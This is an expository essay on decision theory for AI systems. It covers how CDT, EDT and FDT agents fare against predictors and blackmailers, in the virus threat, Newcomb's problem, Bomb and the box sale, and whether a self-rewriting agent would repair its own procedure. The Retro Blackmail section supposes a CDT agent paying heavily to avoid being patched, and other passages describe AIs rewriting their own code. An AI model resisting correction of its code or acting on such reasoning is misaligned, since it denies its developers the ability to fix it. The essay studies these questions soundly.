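The virus also solves the problem Ellsberg identified. If the target refuses, an ordinary threatener must choose whether to carry out a punishment that would leave it worse off, and the target may reasonably doubt that it will. The researcher has given up that choice by releasing a program that only the target can stop.

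### How accurate the predictor has to be

No real predictor is perfect. Let *q* be the probability that the researcher correctly predicts what the AI would do, whether it would pay or refuse. An agent that refuses faces the virus only when the researcher makes a mistake, so its expected loss in millions of dollars is 150(1 − *q*). An agent that pays faces the virus whenever the researcher gets it right, so its expected loss is 100*q*. Refusing is the better policy when

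150(1 − q) < 100q

which means when *q* is greater than 0.6.

| Accuracy of the prediction | Expected loss of an agent that pays | Expected loss of an agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 90% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $0 |

A predictor that is right 60% of the time is only a little better than a coin toss, so the case for refusing in this example does not require extraordinary predictive ability. But the threshold rises as the demand shrinks. For a demand *d* backed by damage *D*, refusing is better when *q* exceeds D/(D + d), which approaches 1 as *d* approaches 0. Suppose the researcher is right 90% of the time and asks for only $15 million. Paying then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 15 = $13.5 million, compared with $15 million for refusing. Even an agent that chooses whole policies should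 pay, so blackmailers can get money from such agents by keeping their demands modest.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Mechanical Blackmail* is an example with a very small demand. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, though both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmailer's letter, because it reasons that if it were to refuse, the letter would probably never have come.

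They then suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying, so the FDT agent refuses. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the agent would pay. (Their paper gives the second figure as 0.011%, which appears to be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

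In the first of these calculations, an FDT agent that holds the letter and means to refuse knows that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes. It gives up $1,000,000 when it could have paid $1,000, to follow a policy that saves it $100 on average. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane for this kind of reason. His objection concerns what makes a decision rational, and it does not change which policy loses less on average.

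### Why good values can increase the danger

To threaten an agent, someone must be able to harm something it cares about. Nearly everyone can hurt a human being, so an AI that cares about human beings is vulnerable to more people than an AI that wants only to make paperclips, which can be threatened only by people able to interfere with paperclips.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three conditions under which extortion works well: the threatener could gain much more than it could lose, the target has little to gain by resisting compared with what it could lose, and the punishment hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener. Benevolent values make the last two easier to meet. The threatener may lose very little by hurting a stranger, but to an AI with these values, the harm is enormous and worth paying almost any sum to prevent.

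Benevolence removes the prisoner's dilemma between copies, but it can make blackmail worse. A benevolent CDT agent that receives the virus would count the researcher's loss as well as its own, for a total of $300 million, and would treat the payment as a transfer that destroys nothing. It therefore has more reason to pay than a selfish agent does. Paying may be harmless if the researcher only wants money to spend on ordinary things. It is a serious mistake if the researcher wants weapons or control of the AI, or if other people learn from the payment that taking hostages works, since the agent's concern for people then gives criminals a motive to endanger them.

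Making the AI care less about people would reduce this danger, but only by making its values wrong. One proposal avoids this by giving the AI a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it cares about just as much, so that blackmailers target that instead.

A better decision procedure helps, but the formula above implies that it helps least when the threatened harm is greatest. If the threatened harm is 1,000 times as bad as giving in, refusing is the better policy only against a predictor that is right more than 99.9% of the time. An AI with excellent values and an excellent decision procedure might therefore still give in to a small demand backed by a threat to kill many people, because it would care about the deaths and no policy can guarantee that the threatener will predict its response correctly.

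### Threats that refusal does not prevent

Refusing works in these examples because the threatener predicts the agent's response and uses that prediction to decide whether to make the threat. Many real threateners do not, such as a criminal who sends the same ransom demand to thousands of computer owners without knowing anything about any particular one. If the agent's policy does not affect the probability of a threat, the agent loses $150 million each time it refuses and $100 million each time it pays. CDT recommends paying, and so do the logical decision theories as long as paying does not attract further threats. The case is different if the criminal tracks how often victims pay, because refusals then make future attacks less profitable, even without prediction.

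Bluffing creates a problem for the threatener instead, because a threat alone doesn't make a CDT agent pay. If the agent expects punishment after a refusal with probability *c*, refusing has an expected cost of 150*c* and paying costs 100, so it pays only when *c* is above two-thirds. A CDT agent that knows its opponent also follows CDT will expect no punishment, because once it has refused, punishing it would only cost the opponent money. So the case against CDT depends on threats that carry themselves out, like the virus, or on threateners who can bind themselves some other way. Software makes such arrangements easier than they are between people, but somebody still has to build them and convince the target that they are real.

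A threatener might also adopt its own policy of threatening everyone, whether or not it predicts that they will pay, to make refusing pointless. If the AI still refuses, both sides lose $150 million, so each side gains by committing first. The arithmetic above treats the threatener's behaviour as fixed, so it can't be used to determine who should give way. The same contest could arise between agents that have no contact and only reason about what the other would do, in which case the threats would be *acausal*.

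An agent can deter a threatener who responds to incentives without refusing every time. Suppose the researcher would gain $100 million from a payment and lose $150 million from a refusal, and knows that the agent pays with probability *p*. The threat is profitable on average only if 100*p* > 150(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.6. An agent that pays 59% of the time therefore makes the threat unprofitable on average. If the virus arrives anyway, through error or spite, this agent's expected loss is $120.5 million, while an agent that always refuses would lose $150 million. This works only if the researcher knows the agent's policy and cares about the average result.

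The audience also affects what a refusal achieves. Armstrong argues in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* that extortion is hard to resist when one threatener faces many possible victims. The threatener can gain overall from punishing one victim at a loss, because the punishment frightens the others. But when a single target, such as a government that does not negotiate with terrorists, faces many would-be threateners, each refusal discourages the others from making threats.

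An AI system that deals with millions of people would probably be in the government's position, and it could accept an occasional punishment to deter many other threats. That reasoning works for money, which the AI can lose in one case and save in the next, but it is much weaker for a threat to do something irreversible on a huge scale. If the threatener goes through with it, there may be no later threats to deter.

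## Whether losing shows that a decision procedure is wrong

The blackmail cases count against EDT and CDT only if an agent that predictably does badly is choosing badly. Many philosophers deny this, and the longest debate about it has been over Newcomb's problem. There, people who would take one box use the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" to point out that those who would take both tend to end up with less money.

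### The causalist reply

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. Schwarz reports in *Why ain'cha rich?* that their standard answer is that this isn't because one-boxers choose better. Lewis and Joyce both defended versions of this answer. They held that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent can only choose the best option still available to it.

Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers each meet a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

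| | The opaque box is full | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get nothing |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 90 people get $1,000 each |

Whether the box is full or empty, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because more of them already had a full box when they chose. If a donor filled the box for people with blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happened to prefer one-boxing, one-boxers would also be richer, but nobody would take that as a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

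Joyce describes a version of the problem without boxes. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Your balance is already set, so refusing the bill won't raise it.

In *Posts on: Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes another argument, in which a friend has looked inside the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would advise you to take both boxes. You can follow this advice without having such a friend, because you already know what it would be.

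The same reasoning applies to the virus that only a payment can stop. A CDT agent that pays has been targeted by someone who exploits agents that pay, and by then paying loses it less than any other option.

### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be rigged against a decision theory. Their example is the rule of picking whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule is absurd, but its followers do well if a predictor pays people for following it and punishes everyone else.

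They deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They suggest that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem.

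Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory (FDT), admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punisher looks only at actions, so the game seems fair, but the FDT agent always loses, while agents that use other decision theories may win.

Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem begs the question. A causalist can agree that outcomes in a fair problem must depend only on what the agent does, but say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Calling the problem fair requires accepting that the contents depend on the agent's choice in FDT's sense of "depend", which is the point in dispute.

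His *Procreation* case raises the opposite problem for the definition. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent in his position. A defender of FDT could call the case unfair because the man's existence depends on what somebody else did. But the payoff in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy also depends on what somebody else does, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that case in FDT's favour.

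*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defence of FDT, replies that critics of fair problems would never hold any other way of making decisions to this standard. No theory wins in every case, since someone can always pay people to abandon it. This answers the complaint that FDT sometimes loses, but it doesn't establish that losing counts against CDT.

### Refusing when the threat has already come

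The refusal that Schwarz calls insane looks worst when the demand is tiny. Suppose you can stop a blackmailer from revealing a secret that would ruin you by paying $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in such a position again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

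Schwarz doesn't think this refutes FDT, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. But it complicates the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents that have received the demand, those that follow CDT lose $1 and those that follow FDT are ruined. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts how rarely they receive a demand. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across many decision problems, however they came to face them. On that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better.

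In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Will MacAskill makes the objection more vivid with a case called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another choice that someone has predicted.

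CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would have too, the box would have been empty, and the agent would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he believes every decision theory should respect. The principle is that an agent that is certain of the payoff of each option should choose the one with the highest payoff.

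Abram Demski replied that a policy should be judged by how well it can be expected to do before the agent has seen anything. Someone who states a decision problem should be able to explain how agents get into it, since the probabilities depend on that explanation. In Bomb, a policy of taking Right costs $100 nearly every time, while an agent with a policy of taking Left loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion, when it dies. If dying is as bad as losing $10 million, the expected loss from that risk is far less than a trillionth of a cent.

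MacAskill had seen this answer in a comment on his draft and rejected it. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. By my earlier probabilities avocado is the better choice, but I should obviously order hummus. Demski responded that the earlier probabilities should be used to score whole policies, and that "order whichever I turn out to like" scores higher than "order avocado regardless". Evaluating policies in advance usually gives the same advice as learning from experience, but the advice differs when what the agent sees depends on a prediction of what it would do on seeing it.

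A commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. An agent that sees a bomb can then tell that it is not the simulated agent and that the predictor has made a mistake, so it can take Right without changing what the simulated agent did. The case works as MacAskill intends only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

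FDT's advice to take Left also depends on extraordinary trust in the predictor. Let *b* be the probability that Left contains a bomb whatever the agent would do, perhaps because the note is a lie. If death is priced at $10 million, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of *b* × $10 million, which is more than $100 once *b* exceeds 1 in 100,000. Few agents could reasonably trust a stranger's note that much, so FDT would also pay the $100 in any realistic version. Bomb is therefore a poor guide to what an FDT machine would do, but this doesn't settle the dispute about rationality, because Schwarz's $1 blackmail case needs a much less reliable predictor.

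### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents can say that they never had a chance at the million. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a CDT agent could avoid any loss but chooses an option that loses money.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer to leave. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

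Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains $3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so a buyer who pays $1 for it loses $0.25 on average. An agent that follows EDT or FDT would buy nothing.

A CDT agent calculates differently, because its purchase can't affect yesterday's prediction. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. A box contains money unless she predicted that the agent would buy it, so the first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be ½ or more. The agent therefore expects at least one box to be worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50, which is $0.50 or more above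 its price, and buys that box. Once it has paid, it takes its own choice into account, concludes that the box is probably empty, and regrets the purchase.

The seller can still profit if she is right only 55% of the time, rather than 75%, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent then expects to gain at least $0.05 but loses about $0.055 on average.

The seller's offer is harder for a causalist to explain away than Newcomb's problem. An agent that buys nothing keeps its money whatever the seller predicted, so its better result doesn't come from a gift. The seller also has a reason to set up the sale, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no obvious reason to give away a large sum. A philosopher may reasonably ignore a loss that nobody would ever arrange, but people would want to arrange this one for a CDT agent with money.

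Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second stage that makes the loss certain. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent can predict that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, and it cannot commit to refusing, so it pays the $0.20. An agent that turned down both offers would lose nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar failure in a problem that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death, a perfect predictor, will come for a man tomorrow in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. Someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1, which would give him a 50% chance of choosing the city where Death isn't. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice. It thinks it already has at least a 50% chance of surviving if it picks the city where Death is less likely to be, so it turns down the coin and dies.

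One answer causalists can give to the box sale is that an agent that buys nothing also makes a mistake. An agent that refuses has probably been predicted to refuse, in which case both boxes hold $3 and it is passing up a $2 profit. This answer is consistent with everything else causalists believe, but it requires them to say that the agent that keeps losing money is the one choosing well.

They can also deny that a rational agent would be predictable. A buyer that could toss a coin the seller couldn't predict would pick a full box half the time and gain $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller with a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly. A seller who can tell when the buyer tosses a coin can also leave both boxes empty in that case.

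A third answer is to change the theory. Some causalists hold that an act is permissible only if it still looks best once the agent knows it will choose that act. None of the three options passes this test. An agent that knows it will take one box should prefer the other, and an agent that knows it will refuse should expect both boxes to be full and so prefer to take one. Schwarz has assumed that the agent should then stay undecided, in a stable state where no option looks better than staying undecided. He grants that some problems have no such state, and isn't sure what to say about them.

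Oesterheld and Conitzer find two other repairs more promising. A CDT agent that follows whatever plan it would have committed to on Monday avoids paying the $0.20, but still buys a box if the sale has only one stage. An agent that uses several probability distributions, and judges each option by its lowest expected value under any of them, refuses to buy and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent can therefore keep the causalist verdict on Newcomb's problem without losing money to the seller, although plain CDT, which an engineer would be most likely to program, does lose money.

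### The agent's question and the builder's question

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of what an agent should do now, given what has already happened, with the question of which agent a builder should build before any of it happens.

| | Best act now, according to CDT | Best agent to have built beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | one that takes one box |
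| Virus that only a payment can stop | pay | one that refuses, if the blackmailer predicts well |
| Bomb | take Right for $100 | one that takes Left, if the predictor is as good as the story claims |
| Box sale | buy a box | one that buys nothing |

MacAskill uses chess to distinguish a standard for judging success from a procedure for making decisions. Checkmate determines who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do worse than one who followed rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory are meant as standards for judging acts. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask how much agents who follow functional decision theory get, which is a question about what kind of agent to be. MacAskill thinks causalists can judge both acts and agents by applying CDT to everything, including acts, rules and characters. Defecting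 in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks that decision theorists should have been asking the builder's question all along. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests which drugs cure a disease. In an experiment on *acts*, the researcher holds the contents of the boxes fixed, and taking both boxes wins by $1,000. In an experiment on *decision theories*, the researcher gives people different theories and lets the predictor examine them, and the people whose theories recommend taking one box end up richer. Both experiments test causal effects, so a person can prefer one-boxing without abandoning causal reasoning.

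EDT also fails by Greene's standard, because its followers end up poor when the boxes are transparent. Greene also addresses the objection that rationality depends on what an agent believes and not on how things turn out. He sets his experiments in an imagined world where the agent's beliefs are accurate, so a theory gets no credit or blame for the agent's ignorance.

Writers sympathetic to FDT have since tried to settle the matter by treating FDT as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer should do so. She might then make one general commitment, to act from now on as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. Someone who kept this commitment would behave much as FDT recommends, without having to believe that she can change the past or that burning to death for the sake of $100 is rational when she does it.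 On this reading, CDT could be the correct theory of rational choice, and FDT a study of which choices to make binding in advance. This seems the most useful way to read FDT for anyone designing a machine, since a designer can install such a commitment without relying on willpower.

### What the builder needs to know

No answer to the builder's question holds in every environment. Schwarz points out that builders would be foolish to build an FDT agent if they expected it to meet someone who punishes FDT agents. Two papers from 2026 help show what the answer depends on.

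Sjölander takes the position of a policy-maker who can decide which theory a whole population will follow. In Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which giving people CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. People with CDT gain *x* from the small box and lose Δ × *z* because the large box is empty more often. CDT is therefore the better theory to hand out if

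Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. Which theory wins depends on whether the prediction responds to the theory, and a predictor can be accurate without responding to it. A predictor who goes only by people's age, sex and education may predict well in the existing population, but her predictions stay the same if the policy-maker then gives everyone CDT. In that case Δ is zero, and CDT wins by $1,000. If she can read people's thoughts, Δ may be close to 1, and EDT then wins by nearly $1,000,000.

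AI systems are more likely than people to face a predictor whose prediction would change if their decision procedure changed, because someone who has a system's code or weights can run it and see what it does. An outsider who has only heard that systems from a certain company tend to pay up is more like the predictor with the census data. Changing a system's decision procedure would not change that outsider's prediction, at least until the company's reputation changed.

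Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that CDT gives the right answer in both kinds of case. He argues that people should take both boxes in Newcomb problems that somebody could set up today, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only moderately accurate. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, so she couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in that box.

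Suppose an agent thinks it has probability *s* of being the simulation, and it cares how much money the real participant gets. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it isn't, so CDT recommends one box whenever *s* is above about 0.1%. This makes CDT much less vulnerable to people who predict an AI by running it, provided that the AI realises it may be in a simulation. The AI must also care what the real participant gets, which it would if it cared about the state of the world rather than its own money. The argument doesn't apply when someone predicts the AI by studying its code or past behaviour without running it. Neal himself thinks that CDT is right to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

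### If causalists are right about the act

If CDT correctly answers the agent's question, the premise that CDT recommends acts that are bad by the agent's own values is false, because an AI that pays to stop the virus is doing the best thing it can. The same premise about EDT is still true, because by causalist standards an EDT agent that pays for good news about a scandal is wasting its money.

The warning about CDT needs rewording but still applies. An AI that runs CDT would predictably do worse, by its own values and its builders', than some other AI the builders could have made. Causalists can agree, because the builders choose the design before the prediction is made, and their choice affects it. If an AI hands a weapon to a blackmailer, the harm to the victims is the same whether the AI or its designers acted irrationally.

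The reworded warning covers fewer situations. It applies when predictions or threats come after the design and respond to it. It also applies to copies of a program that one company makes for many customers, because the company's choice of design causes every copy's behavior. It doesn't apply to a blackmailer who threatens everybody, or to a prediction made before the builders started work.

It also gives less support to the search for one ideal decision theory. MacAskill expects the best procedure to put into an AI to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the AI's surroundings and computing power. Schwarz would build a CDT agent and adjust what it wants, so that concern for its copy makes it cooperate and pride makes it refuse blackmail. Evolution may have dealt with the problem this way in humans. In an AI that is supposed to have correct values, though, such pride would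 be a defect, because the AI would let people come to harm rather than give in, even when giving in was better for everyone it cared about.

A CDT agent that can rewrite its own code before anyone predicts its behaviour has the same causal reasons as its designers to choose a different decision procedure.

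## Whether an agent would repair its own decision procedure

A clever agent that keeps losing money to blackmailers would presumably notice, work out why, and rewrite the part of itself responsible. If so, designers could leave its decision procedure flawed, and the argument's fourth premise would be false. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because someone can accept that CDT and EDT are flawed and still conclude that nobody needs to fix them in advance.

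In its early years, under the name Singularity Institute, MIRI imagined building a "seed" AI that would improve itself into a superintelligence. Many of the seed's parts would start out flawed, and the AI would examine them and replace them with better ones. On LessWrong in 2026, Eli Tyre asked why the seed's decision theory had to be right from the start, when the AI could study its own exploitability just as the researchers were doing.

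Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept much of this objection. Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision, and an intelligent agent generally has an incentive to make it well. They agree that a CDT or EDT agent able to rewrite itself would get rid of much of its bad behaviour. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* goes further, conceding that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it.

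The remaining dispute is about what the agent would turn into. A pure CDT agent evaluates a proposed change to its code by what the change would cause. It will therefore repair a flaw if keeping the flaw would cause losses, but not if the losses seem to have some other source. A procedure is *reflectively stable* if an agent that uses it sees no reason to replace it. CDT is not reflectively stable, but a procedure can be stable and still be bad.

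### Before and after copying

Soares and Fallenstein show the problem with a four-step version of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, with the same payoffs as before.

| Time | What happens | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | The agent may rewrite itself | Bind itself to cooperate |
| t = 2 | Someone copies the agent | |
| t = 3 | Each copy may rewrite itself | Leave the code alone |
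| t = 4 | The copies play each other | Defect, unless already bound |

At t = 1, any change to the code will end up in both copies. If the agent leaves its code alone, both will defect and it will get 1. If it binds itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2. The change causes the better result, so CDT recommends it, and the agent would give up almost a full unit of payoff to make it.

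Suppose the agent misses that chance. At t = 3 there are two copies of it, and neither can affect whether the other changes its code. As in the original game, each copy gets 1 more by not binding itself, whatever the other does. Both therefore leave their code alone, and each gets 1.

The order of events therefore matters. If developers make thousands of copies of a CDT agent and only then let the copies rewrite themselves, the copies start at t = 3. Each copy can see that they would all do better if they all changed, but concludes that changing itself would not cause the others to change.

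### Son-of-CDT

An agent that expects many Newcomb-like problems would not want to bind itself separately for each one. Alice and Bob, two firm believers in CDT, work this out in a dialogue in the discussion of *Can you control the past*. They agree that someone who meets Newcomb's problem by surprise should take both boxes, and that someone who can commit beforehand should commit to taking one. Alice then suggests committing now, just in case. Bob doesn't object, though he doubts they will ever meet this exact problem.

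If Alice extends her suggestion to every problem she might meet later, she gets a new decision procedure called *Son-of-CDT*. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* should become an agent that always does what would have been best, judged by the causal effects as seen from time *t*.

Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday, and two infallible predictors each offer it Newcomb's problem on Tuesday. The first predictor reads the agent's new code on Monday evening. The second copies the old code on Monday morning, works out what the agent will turn itself into, and predicts what the new agent will do.

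At noon, the agent can cause the first predictor to fill its opaque box by changing itself to take only that box. The second predictor's forecast is based on a copy that already exists, which the agent can't influence, so the agent treats that forecast as fixed. Whatever the chance that the second opaque box is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore changes itself to take one box from the first predictor and both from the second. It gets $1,000,000 from the first and $1,000 from the second, while an FDT agent would get $1,000,000 from each.

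Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same behaviour and says that the moment when the CDT agent wrote the new code has "magical significance" to the new agent, Son-of-CDT. Any agents that Son-of-CDT builds will treat the same moment as special. Son-of-CDT is reflectively stable because it judges every later rewrite from the standpoint of Monday noon, and by that standard it already has the best available code.

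The cut-off depends more on what the rewrite can causally affect than on when things happen. The agent still can't influence a predictor who starts work on Wednesday but uses only Monday morning's copy, or a distant agent that no signal from Monday's rewrite could ever reach.

In one online discussion, a commenter initially disputed this description, arguing that a CDT agent that wanted paperclips would build a successor with a logical decision theory, because the successor would win more resources and make more paperclips. The commenter later conceded that this assumed the predictor would update its forecast when the successor appeared. If the forecast depends only on the parent's code, a CDT parent expects a one-boxing successor to cost it $1,000.

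The label can also mislead because what a CDT agent would become depends on what it expects to encounter. If it expected someone to give large rewards to agents that choose the action that comes first alphabetically, it would turn itself into such an agent.

### Retro Blackmail

In Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein replace the generous predictor with a hostile researcher, who can do much more harm than withholding a million dollars. As in Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher has a virus that, once released, would cost each side $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. This time the researcher predicts the AI from a copy of its *original* source code. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to predict how the AI will rewrite itself, if at all.

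The obvious rewrite is a patch that makes the AI refuse to pay. If the AI would apply this patch, the researcher can work that out from the original code and will not release the virus, so the AI loses nothing.

A CDT agent looks at the choice differently.

| | Researcher predicts that the AI will apply the patch | Researcher predicts that it will not |
|---|---|---|
| AI applies the patch | no virus, loses nothing | virus, AI refuses, loses $150 million |
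| AI leaves its code alone | no virus, loses nothing | virus, AI pays, loses $100 million |

The prediction comes from a copy that the agent can no longer influence, so the agent compares the two rows within each column. The patch makes no difference in the first column and costs an extra $50 million in the second. If the agent assigns probability *r* to the second column, it expects the patch to cost 50*r* million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent could consistently set *r* to 1. It would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

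After paying $49 million to prevent the repair, the CDT agent would go on to pay the researcher $100 million, for a total loss of $149 million. An agent that willingly applied the patch would have lost nothing.

The agent in this case is free to apply the patch, and agents that would do so are safe. A CDT agent declines because it believes it is too late for a patch to help. One reader of an explanation of the case suspected that it was cheating, because the researcher seems to go back in time and stop the agent from improving itself, but the researcher doesn't prevent the agent from applying the patch.

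If engineers install the patch themselves, it protects the AI only if it leads the researcher to expect that the AI will refuse to pay. Suppose they install it after the theft, and the researcher neither knows about it nor could have predicted it from the stolen code. The researcher releases the virus, and the AI refuses to pay and loses $150 million instead of $100 million.

The researcher in Retro Blackmail also has a difficult task, because they must predict how an AI will rewrite itself and then how the rewritten AI will respond to a threat. As in the earlier case, being right more than 60% of the time would be enough to make refusing the better policy with these payoffs, but even that could be difficult for an AI that changes itself heavily. Access to the original is less of an obstacle, because if developers release a model's weights for anyone to download, other people will still have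 copies of the original version whatever happens to the model later.

A CDT agent may be able to follow the policy that would have been best to choose in advance while still using CDT. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the idea, which Neal also uses, that an agent facing a predictor may itself be the predictor's simulation. They look for reasonable beliefs about which instance the agent is that would lead it to follow that policy.

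Applied to Retro Blackmail, the idea works like this. The researcher predicts the AI by running the old code, and the AI cares about the real AI's money whether or not it is the simulation. Assume, to make things hard, that it expects the other instance to leave its code alone. If it is the simulation, applying the patch persuades the researcher to hold back the virus and saves the real AI $100 million. If it is the real AI, applying the patch costs $50 million. With a probability *s* of being the simulation, it should apply the patch when

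100s > 50(1 − s)

which means when *s* is greater than one-third. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be either one would apply the patch for purely causal reasons. This defence fails, though, against a researcher who can predict the AI without running it.

### What an EDT agent would become

Soares and Fallenstein note that EDT is unstable too, but an EDT agent would change into something different. In Retro Blackmail, it applies the patch if it can before the virus arrives, because doing so is strong evidence that the researcher predicted it would. EDT goes wrong when the agent has already seen conclusive evidence. For example, if an EDT agent sees the million in a transparent box and only then rewrites itself, its successor will take both boxes.

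| | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads the code after the rewrite | one box | one box | one box |
| Predictor used the earlier code, and the agent has not seen inside the box | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Agent saw the million before the rewrite | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an EDT agent would not necessarily become an updateless version of itself, one that judges each act by how good the news would have been before it observed anything. In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy an agent that will be able to pay $1 to send the other side $10. Each can choose either a simple program that never pays or an updateless EDT agent. Alice follows EDT and thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either.

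If both deploy updateless agents, those agents will almost certainly make the same choice. Alice's updateless agent would therefore pay, since paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and not paying is worth about nothing. But Alice believes that her own choice of agent is no evidence about which agent Bob will deploy or what it will do. She therefore sees a 50% chance of receiving $10 whatever she deploys, and an agent that pays would only waste $1, so she deploys the program that never pays. If Bob reasons the same way, both get nothing, although two updateless agents would have earned them $9 each.

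Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent's successor would help agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's choice at the time of the rewrite, and would ignore any new correlations of its own. It would also want to learn more about which agents those were, and would adjust whom it helped accordingly. The argument assumes that the agents can't observe or predict one another. If two agents, Alice and Bob, could each see which successor the other had deployed, Alice would do much better to deploy an updateless one.

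So CDT and EDT agents that start with identical values can both rewrite themselves, both become stable, and still disagree about what to do.

### Is an aligned CDT agent good enough?

Even if self-repair is incomplete, the remaining flaw may be too small to worry about. Michael Cohen defended this position against Yudkowsky in a 2018 Facebook discussion. Cohen agreed with MIRI about almost everything else, but he was more than 99% confident that an aligned, superintelligent causal decision theorist would secure humanity's future. He understood that it would soon stop being a causal decision theorist, and he trusted whatever it chose to become. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to problems he considered more urgent, such as how to give an AI goals about its environment.

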